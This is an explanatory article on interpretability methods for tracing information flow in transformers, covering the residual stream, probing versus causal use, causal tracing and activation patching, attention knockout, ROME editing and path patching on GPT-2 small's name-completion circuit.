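# Tracing information flow in transformers with causal and program-analysis methods

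## What does it mean for information to flow through a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Given some text, such a model produces a score for every word or word-piece that might come next. Tracing information flow means finding out which parts of the text affected that prediction, and through which internal steps. For example, given the text "Anna put the keys in the drawer. The keys are in the", a competent model continues with "drawer", so information about that earlier word must have reached the end of the text. Its route is hard to find because the network mixes its inputs many times before producing a prediction.

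Researchers trace information flow with two families of methods. Causal methods change something inside the network and observe how the output changes. Program-analysis methods adapt techniques that computer scientists have developed since the 1970s to determine which parts of a program can affect which others. Both require a description of the network as separate parts with connections between them.

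### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Most of the models studied are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and its relatives. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The computation can be pictured as a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer. Each column has a running vector, the residual stream, that goes from the bottom of the grid to the top. Every layer holds several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network), which read the running vector and add their output to it. At the top of the last column, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into scores for the next token, called logits.

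*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers affect each other only through what they add to it and read from it. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this.

An attention head does two separable jobs. To work out where to copy from, it computes a query from the vector at the current position i and a key from the vector at every position j up to and including i. The match between query and key sets an attention weight aᵢⱼ, and the weights for each i are positive and sum to one. To work out what to copy, the head multiplies each vector xⱼ by a value matrix and an output matrix, which combine into a single matrix W. It then adds this sum to the residual stream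 at position i:

Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, over all j ≤ i

In the example, a head at the final "the" might put most of its weight on "drawer" (query and key) and copy over something that raises the score of "drawer" (value and output). Elhage and colleagues show how cleanly these two steps separate with a thought experiment on models that have attention but no MLPs. If we run such a model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The rest of the model's nonlinearity is therefore in choosing where to copy from.

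The MLP is simpler to trace because it reads only the vector at one position and adds its result to the same position. Layer normalisation also works on one position at a time. So only attention moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier positions to later ones, because the causal mask stops a position from attending to later ones.

Because components only add their outputs, the final scores can be written as a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each head and each MLP at the last position, plus one for the last token's embedding. The sum doesn't fully solve the tracing problem, because the term for a head in layer 20, for example, depends on everything that earlier layers wrote at the positions the head copied from.

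### Counting the routes

A transformer can be treated as a graph. Each component at each position is a node, and an arrow goes from one node to another if the second reads something the first wrote. Arrows only lead to later components, at the same position or a later one, so the graph has no loops and is called a directed acyclic graph. Each path along the arrows is a route by which information could travel.

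Ferrando and colleagues give a tiny case with two layers, where each layer is a single head reduced to one matrix, W₁ or W₂. With input x and unembedding U, the first layer turns x into x + xW₁, the second does the same to the result with W₂, and multiplying out gives

output = xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

There are four terms, one for each path: around both heads, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each additional layer of this kind doubles the number of paths.

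That example ignores token positions, which greatly increase the number of routes. In a simplified model with four tokens, three layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, information at each layer can either stay in its column or move to any column further right. A route from token 1 to the top of column 4 is determined by where the information sits after layer 1 and after layer 2, which gives ten possible routes. Token 2 has six routes, token 3 has three, and token 4 has one. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model of 32 layers, the same calculation gives about 10⁵⁹ routes from the first token to the last position, but only 32 from the next-to-last token. Real models have many heads in each layer, so the true numbers are larger.

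All of these routes are open, because attention weights can be tiny but the formula never makes them exactly zero for a permitted position. A single attention layer is therefore enough to connect every token to every later column. The graph does rule out any effect of later tokens on earlier positions. It also rules out any effect of the other columns on the next-token prediction after the last attention layer, because no remaining component can move information into the last column. Apart from these exceptions, a given input could nearly always have affected a given output, whatever the prompt or model.

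Counting paths, rather than checking whether one exists, still doesn't give a useful definition of information flow, because early positions have far more paths than later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as a predictable asymmetry in favour of early positions. It adds that the last position, which alone produces the next token, is also where the most information must be compressed into one vector. Researchers on graph neural networks call this compression over-squashing. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) applies the concept to language models and notes that it is commonly measured by sensitivity, which is how much a node's vector after several layers responds to a change in another node's starting vector. However, the way one adds up influence over the paths matters a great deal. *RIFT* (2026), which tests attribution methods against interventions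 on the input, finds that the abundance of paths from early tokens distorts specifically the scores that include every path. A useful method therefore has to estimate how much information passed along a route and whether it affected the answer.

### Three meanings of "flow"

Researchers use the word "flow" in at least three senses, so one has to define it before asking how much information flowed.

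Information flow sometimes means that information can be decoded from a model's internal state. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

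Sometimes information flow means mathematical dependence, in the sense that some change to the state would change the output. This is a weak condition, and given the path counts above, almost every state in the network meets it.

Information flow can also mean a causal effect on a particular behaviour. The standard way to measure this is activation patching, in which the researcher picks a metric, such as the logit of "drawer" minus the logit of "table", replaces a state with a specific alternative, and records how the metric changes. The result depends on both the replacement and the behaviour being measured. For example, a state could strongly affect whether the next word is a noun without affecting which noun it is.

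Decodability can fail to track information flow even in a system with only two random bits. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) considers a message M, which is a fair coin flip, and a second, independent coin flip Z. One node sends Z. Another sends the exclusive-or (XOR) of M and Z, written M⊕Z, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. A third node receives both signals.

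| M | Z | M⊕Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an observer sees only that M⊕Z is 1. M could be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the observer has learned nothing about it. Seeing only Z is equally useless. In the notation of information theory, I(M; Z) = 0 and I(M; M⊕Z) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. With both signals in hand, M follows at once, and I(M; Z, M⊕Z) is a full bit. Someone who checks the connections one by one will conclude that the message vanished and then reappeared out of nowhere at the third node. (A linear probe would fail here even with both signals as input, since no weighted sum and threshold can compute XOR.)

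Venkatesh and colleagues define a connection as carrying information about the message M if its signal and M are statistically dependent given some subset of the other signals at that moment, which may be empty. This definition covers cases that simpler tests miss. Testing each signal in combination with only one other fails when the message is hidden with two coin flips instead of one. Testing each signal given all the others fails when a duplicate of M⊕Z travels on a third connection, because neither copy adds anything once the other is known. They prove that under their definition, information about M can't disappear and come back, and that whenever an output depends on M, an unbroken path of information-carrying connections leads to it from the input.

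One drawback of this guarantee is the computation it requires. A layer of 12 heads over 100 tokens produces 1,200 outputs, so there are 2¹¹⁹⁹ subsets to check for each one. The definition also has an odd consequence, which the paper acknowledges: the node that sends Z counts as carrying information about M, though it never received M and only flipped a coin. No method that only observes the signals can avoid this, because Z and M⊕Z are statistically identical. This kind of flow is also not conserved. It can start at a node that received none, stop anywhere, or exist in several copies, so the usual mathematics of flow in pipes does not apply. An experimenter who can intervene can distinguish Z from M⊕Z by flipping M while holding the coin Z fixed, which changes only M⊕Z.

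### Information that is present and unused

Trained networks also show the opposite failure, in which a probe finds information that the model doesn't use. The graph alone guarantees some cases. For example, after the last attention layer, the vector above "drawer" may well encode that word in a form that any probe could read, but no path leads from there to the next-token prediction.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer models, with one head per layer, trained on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one still open. The nesting depth at each point could be decoded from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy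 on those versions. Masking the single attention connection from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

The models do not ignore depth entirely. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that these same directions help compute where the head attends. The deletion experiment shows only that the model can do without them in the residual stream. The models are also very small, and one token determines the answer in their task, which favours a single sharp connection.

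*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. The correct answer could therefore be read linearly from the final layer, but the unembedding, which is also a linear readout of that layer, gave a different one.

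A state can also affect how information flows without containing that information. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, describe a node that outputs M + W if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, where M is 0 or 1 and W comes from another node and is independent of M. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is below −1, the output is always 0, whatever M is. A probe for M on the node that supplies W will find nothing, yet removing that node changes how the output depends on M. This can easily happen in attention, where a query may determine that a head copies from "drawer" without containing any information about drawers.

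Something similar seems to happen in vision transformers that count objects in images. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer states changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them, while replacing some final-layer states didn't change it, even though the count was easy to decode there. Observation can still suggest where to intervene, though it doesn't guarantee that any single intervention will work. In their own experiments on small networks trained on biased data, Venkatesh and colleagues found that cutting the connections with the largest measured flow about a protected attribute, such as gender, reduced the bias of the output the most.

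### Terms from causal inference

An intervention sets some quantity to a chosen value, overriding its normal causes, and lets the rest of the system run as usual. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on a particular run if one thing had been different and all else had stayed the same. Venkatesh and colleagues, writing about brains, call counterfactual measures "a purely theoretical notion", since nobody can replay the same moment in a brain. Anyone with a transformer's weights can replay its forward pass, so a counterfactual for a transformer is a second run with one state changed. This is a large part of why causal methods have done so well on these models.

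A component can affect the output directly or indirectly. In the two-layer formula above, the first head contributes xW₁U directly and xW₁W₂U indirectly, through the second head. To measure the direct effect alone, an experimenter changes the first head's output while holding the second head's output at its original value. In this linear example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a real transformer, the first head can also change the second head's attention weights, so the two effects need not add up to the total.

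### Terms from program analysis

The vocabulary of program analysis is easiest to see on a few lines of code:

```
a := input()
b := 7
if a > 0 then c := 1 else c := 0
d := c + 2
```

The last line has a data dependence on `c` because it reads `c`. `c` has a control dependence on `a` because `a` determines which assignment runs, even though no number passes from `a` to `c`. *Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow* (Crichton, 2022) defines the backward slice of a variable as the code that can influence its value. A slicer finds this code by following both kinds of dependence backwards. The slice of `d` is every line except the one that sets `b`. A static slice like this one holds for all inputs, while a dynamic slice concerns a single run.

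Taint tracking goes forwards, marking data from a chosen source as tainted and passing the mark on as the program runs, under rules called a policy. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley describe a typical policy in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, in which the result of an operation is tainted if either input is. They call a missed flow undertainting and a false alarm overtainting. The four lines above show how an implicit flow causes undertainting. If `a` is marked, the policy leaves `c` unmarked because `c` only ever receives the constants 1 and 0, although anyone who sees `c` knows whether `a` was positive.

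A transformer has no such if-statements and runs the same operations for every prompt. Attention weights are the closest thing it has to a branch. The value-output path resembles a data dependence and the query-key path resembles a control dependence, so a taint policy for a transformer must specify whether a mark on a query or key spreads to what the head copies. If it doesn't, the analysis misses implicit flows. If it does, marks spread even faster than they would through copying alone, and the usual problem in applications is that everything ends up marked.

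An analysis is sound if it reports every flow that exists, and precise if it reports no others. Crichton proves soundness for a slicer through a property called noninterference, which requires that if two runs agree on everything the analysis lists as a dependency of a result, they produce the same result. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analysis that declares everything dependent on everything is sound. In ordinary software, a sound slicer can still exclude much of the code. Crichton cites measurements on realistic codebases in which the average slice was about a third of the program. The same backward search from a transformer's next-token prediction, using only the arrows in the graph, returns every token in the prompt and every component in the model. It excludes only the work done in the other columns after the last attention layer has read them.

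## How does causal tracing find where information is carried?

A transformer's graph rules out very few routes for information, so researchers narrow them down by experiment. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the experimenter corrupts the input, restores one internal state to its original value, and measures how much of the correct answer is recovered. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find where GPT models recall facts.

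### Three runs on one prompt

A model that knows the landmark completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues run it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The other words stay intact, but the model usually loses the answer.
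3. In the restored run, the input is just as noisy, but the experimenter overwrites the state at one position and one layer with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation runs as usual.

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(i, l) its probability after restoring position i at layer l. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of (i, l) = P\*(i, l) − P\*

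*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose that restoring one state raises the probability to 0.401 (an invented figure). The indirect effect of that state is then 0.400, or 43% of the total. The state one layer higher could easily have an indirect effect of 43% too, because the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next. The percentages for different states can therefore add up to far more than 100%, so they are not shares of the total effect.

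Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a heat map of the grid. For a 10-token prompt and a 48-layer model, this takes 480 runs per noise sample.

### Origins in mediation analysis

The two formulas come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this framework to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

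Vig and colleagues measured bias as the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it takes when the prompt has "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

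Changing just 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them. The heads also acted largely independently, since the effect of changing them all at once differed by at most 11.3% from the sum of their separate effects. Factual recall showed a less clear pattern.

### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, and they repeated each trace with ten noise samples. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

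Restoration worked in two regions of the grid. The late site, in the upper layers at the last token, was expected because the model computes its prediction from the top of that column. Restoring the very last state brings back the whole answer by construction. The early site, a new discovery, is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the model predicts the answer. Restoring one state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

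A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier components have added, so this result doesn't show which component mattered. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. At the late site, attention mattered more. Restoring a run of attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

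They also restored a state while freezing the MLPs in later layers, at the same token position, to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they must normally work through those MLPs. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already included the MLPs' output. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

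These are averages, and some prompts don't fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In other cases no token of the subject's name stood out. The average pattern also held in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first layers was more visibly involved in those models than in GPT-2 XL.

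### Restoring and corrupting are different tests

Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run. An experimenter can also put corrupted states into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the first method as testing whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour and the second as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree even in a circuit where two components, A and B, feed a third.

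| How the third component combines A and B | Restoring A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |
| It needs either one (OR) | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still clean |

So a researcher who only restores states will miss A and B in the first circuit, and one who only corrupts them will miss both in the second. In real transformers, an attention head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND, while a backup head that takes over when another fails behaves like an OR. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which interactions between sites researchers cannot detect by patching one site at a time.

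A site can also pass the restoring test even though other components did some of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" into the column above "Peace", and a neuron in that column responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word stops the model from producing "Prize". Restoring therefore finds a cross-section of the route where all the needed information has come together, while corrupting finds the other parts as well.

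The same caution applies to the early site. A clean state at layer 15 contains the results of all the layers below it, so its large effect shows where usable information about the subject is available, but not necessarily where the model produced it. The state is also sufficient only together with the rest of the prompt, which the noise left untouched. The model can still use the words "is in downtown" to determine which fact about the Space Needle to give.

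### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds states that carry information, but not when that information moves to the last column. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied that transfer with attention knockout, which removes chosen attention connections. An attention head uses softmax to turn its query-key scores into weights. Setting the score for one pair of positions to minus infinity before softmax makes that pair's weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. Doing this in every head of a layer stops one position from attending to the other in that layer. This tests whether connections, rather than states, are necessary.

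Blocking attention in a single layer is often not enough, because the same information may pass through a neighbouring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers for this came earlier. The last position thus seems to receive information about the relation, which indicates the kind of answer needed, before it receives information about the subject.

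They then looked at what the subject's column contains by the time information passes from it to the last position. They applied the unembedding to its state, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, the list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of early MLPs to zero, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

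Finally, an attention layer picks out the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top token was the model's eventual answer. For MLPs the figure was 31.3%. When the last position was blocked from attending to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was doing more than copying that state's top token.

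The measurements of what the subject's column contains rely on decoding, which can find information that a model doesn't use. Geva and colleagues also found causal evidence. When they replaced the subject's states with versions from earlier layers, attention extracted the answer up to 50% less often. Their blocking method can still miss routes, because information that crosses below the blocked window or passes through a third position still gets through.

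*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) combines knockout with restoration on a different kind of model, a 28-layer encoder that chooses among answer options. Each option has a name, a description, and a marker token where the model reads the option's score. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name rather than the description in 67% of a sample of 320 questions. Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut this to 16%, while accuracy with the names in their original places stayed at 90%. Restoring the markers' clean states worked only from layer 16 on. This makes sense because a marker restored earlier would still read the misplaced name in later layers. The two methods agree closely, but they were tested only on synthetic questions and a single architecture. Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing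 that the model would read the names in its first third, which these results contradict.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

A patching experiment can only reveal information that differs between its two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" reveals where the model handles the landmark's identity. Translating the sentence into Italian reveals where the model handles the language, but may not affect how it recalls the landmark's location. Adding noise to the subject removes much more information, including that the prompt mentions a landmark.

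Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much this choice matters. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with subjects of equal length, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token. With noise, they found the clear peak near layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported. When they replaced the subject instead, the peak was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a replaced subject. Part of this gap may arise because two landmarks share some of the information that noise destroys.

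Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise causes a worse problem by putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. They tested this on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the answer from earlier in the sentence, and on clean prompts they gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", they favoured "John" in the same way. When noise was added to the second "John" instead, their attention split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that control where they attend brought back the full preference for the right name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had therefore damaged the mechanism as well as removing information. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks, since replacement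 gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

The measure of success matters too. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct token, while many later studies use the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda scale as

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The two measures can rank positions differently. With replaced subjects, the summed effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. In the last case the middle of the name mattered more than its end, which goes against the original finding.

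Probability is an exponential function of the logits, so the effect of a logit change depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the correct token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% only to 0.7%. A component can therefore look important or negligible depending on what the other components contribute. Probability also can't fall below zero, so it tends to miss components that work against the right answer when the corrupted run gives that answer almost no chance. Logit difference can mislead too, because a corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that simply breaks the model will weaken that preference and look like a recovery. They advise computing several metrics and checking the two logits separately.

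Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of several MLP layers together with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Joint restoration may keep corrupted information out of the whole window, or the layers may do something together that none can do alone. In either case the result describes the whole window, so a peak plotted at layer 17 can't be attributed to layer 17 alone. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise where possible, using logit difference as the metric, and trying single layers first.

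### What later work kept and changed

Most of the experiments described so far used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small, old models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on four newer models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens using context from both sides. All four had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs contributed most of the effect, and a late site, where attention did. The early site therefore doesn't depend on reading text from left to right.

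Later studies have given less support to the division of labour between MLPs and attention. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found no such division in many traces of individual facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several families of models by blocking the output of whole MLP and attention layers. In models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more at the last subject token than MLPs did.

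Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides each MLP layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) used one set of facts to choose a layer in each model and another set to test it. Restoring the chosen layers, 44 in Qwen3 and 19 in Mixtral, also helped on the new facts, though layer 21 did slightly better in Mixtral. The effect could be narrowed to a single expert in Qwen3, but in Mixtral it required the whole set of experts that had processed the token.

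Newer studies of recall have also found more than one route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses prompts in which the right answer depends on a named year. In all four models tested, the year changed the state at the last subject token, and attention heads then read from that state, much as Geva and colleagues would expect. Information about the year also reached the last position directly, where MLPs turned it into a preference for the right answer. The two contributions were additive, and the models used both routes for most prompts.

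A fact given in the prompt travels through a model differently from one stored in the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the sentence "My dog's name is Pepper" and asked for the name. Across seven such facts, blocking attention from the answer position to the subject didn't reduce the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Blocking attention to the name removed 59% of that benefit, but only when done in layers 23 to 27. The rest came through other tokens. The researchers couldn't run this test on the newer Qwen3.5-2B because some of its blocks combine all past tokens into one running state, which leaves no separate connection to each earlier token that could be blocked.

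### From carrying a fact to storing it

Meng and colleagues went beyond their traces and proposed that the middle MLPs store the facts. They tested this by editing the weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. A key vector k represents the subject, and multiplying it by W returns a value vector v with information about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris", then alters W so that Wk = v while disturbing other entries as little as possible. The edits worked, even on reworded prompts, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

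If so, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. Editors usually targeted early to middle layers because tracing effects peak there on average, but many individual facts had their peak elsewhere. The researchers scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

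rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's results alone may leave little for tracing to explain, since it scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but tracing never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most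 when they edited the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. Layers add to a shared residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others have written. On this view, the traces correctly show where a forward pass carries information about a fact, but that isn't necessarily the best place to change weights to alter the fact. Tracing may still help identify the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at others.

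Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, cast doubt more generally on using edits as evidence of where a model stores information. They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case where edits at random locations changed behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. By the same reasoning, the results of Hase and colleagues show that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but can't show that it found the wrong place.

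It is also unclear whether the edited entries are facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* used ROME to make a model write "is" instead of "are" after "the authors". The change didn't spread to other plural subjects such as "the pilots", so the edit seems to have altered a word pattern rather than a grammar rule. Traces can also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in a single layer, rephrasing the prompt should not change which layer the trace finds.

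## How are the connections between components traced?

Activation patching can show that a head's output affects the answer, but not which later components use it. If we replace the output of a head in layer 3, the change can reach every later component, so the measured effect combines the effects of all the routes from that head to the answer. Path patching separates these routes by changing what one component receives from another, while the other components still receive the original output.

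### Changing one path at a time

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the principle with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁. Their outputs add up as in a transformer. For an input x, the network computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path. To patch one path, the experimenter substitutes a different input in that place only. In an invented example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original input is 1 and the substitute is 0. The network originally outputs 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. If only the path through both layers carries the substitute, the output is (0 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 4, so that path has an effect of 8. Activation patching would replace the whole output of f₀ and measure an effect of 10, because f₀ also adds 2 directly to the network's output.

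The effect of patching paths together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The path that skips f₀ but goes through f₁ has an effect of 5. Patching it together with the path through both layers has an effect of 9, rather than the sum of 13, because f₁ is nonlinear.

A real transformer has far too many paths to treat each one separately. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who introduced path patching, grouped together all the routes from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver that don't pass through another attention head. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. Their procedure takes four forward passes:

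1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on an altered prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by the altered one and every other head frozen at its saved original output. The model recomputes its MLPs and layer normalisation as usual. Save what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with the value from step 3. Everything after the receiver runs as usual.

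Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route that passes through a third head. In step 4 the sender's output is back to normal and only the signal that reached the receiver is altered, so any change in the answer must come from that connection. The connection still includes routes through MLPs, because the model recomputes their outputs. Freezing the MLPs as well would limit the measurement to a narrower route.

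### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang and colleagues used this method on indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda later borrowed. For example, the right answer for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, scored the right name higher than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The altered prompts had three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

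They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct path from each head to the final residual stream showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counting from 0) supported the right answer most. These are the copying heads that noise disrupted in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. From the last token, they attend mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the state at a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and applied the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers.

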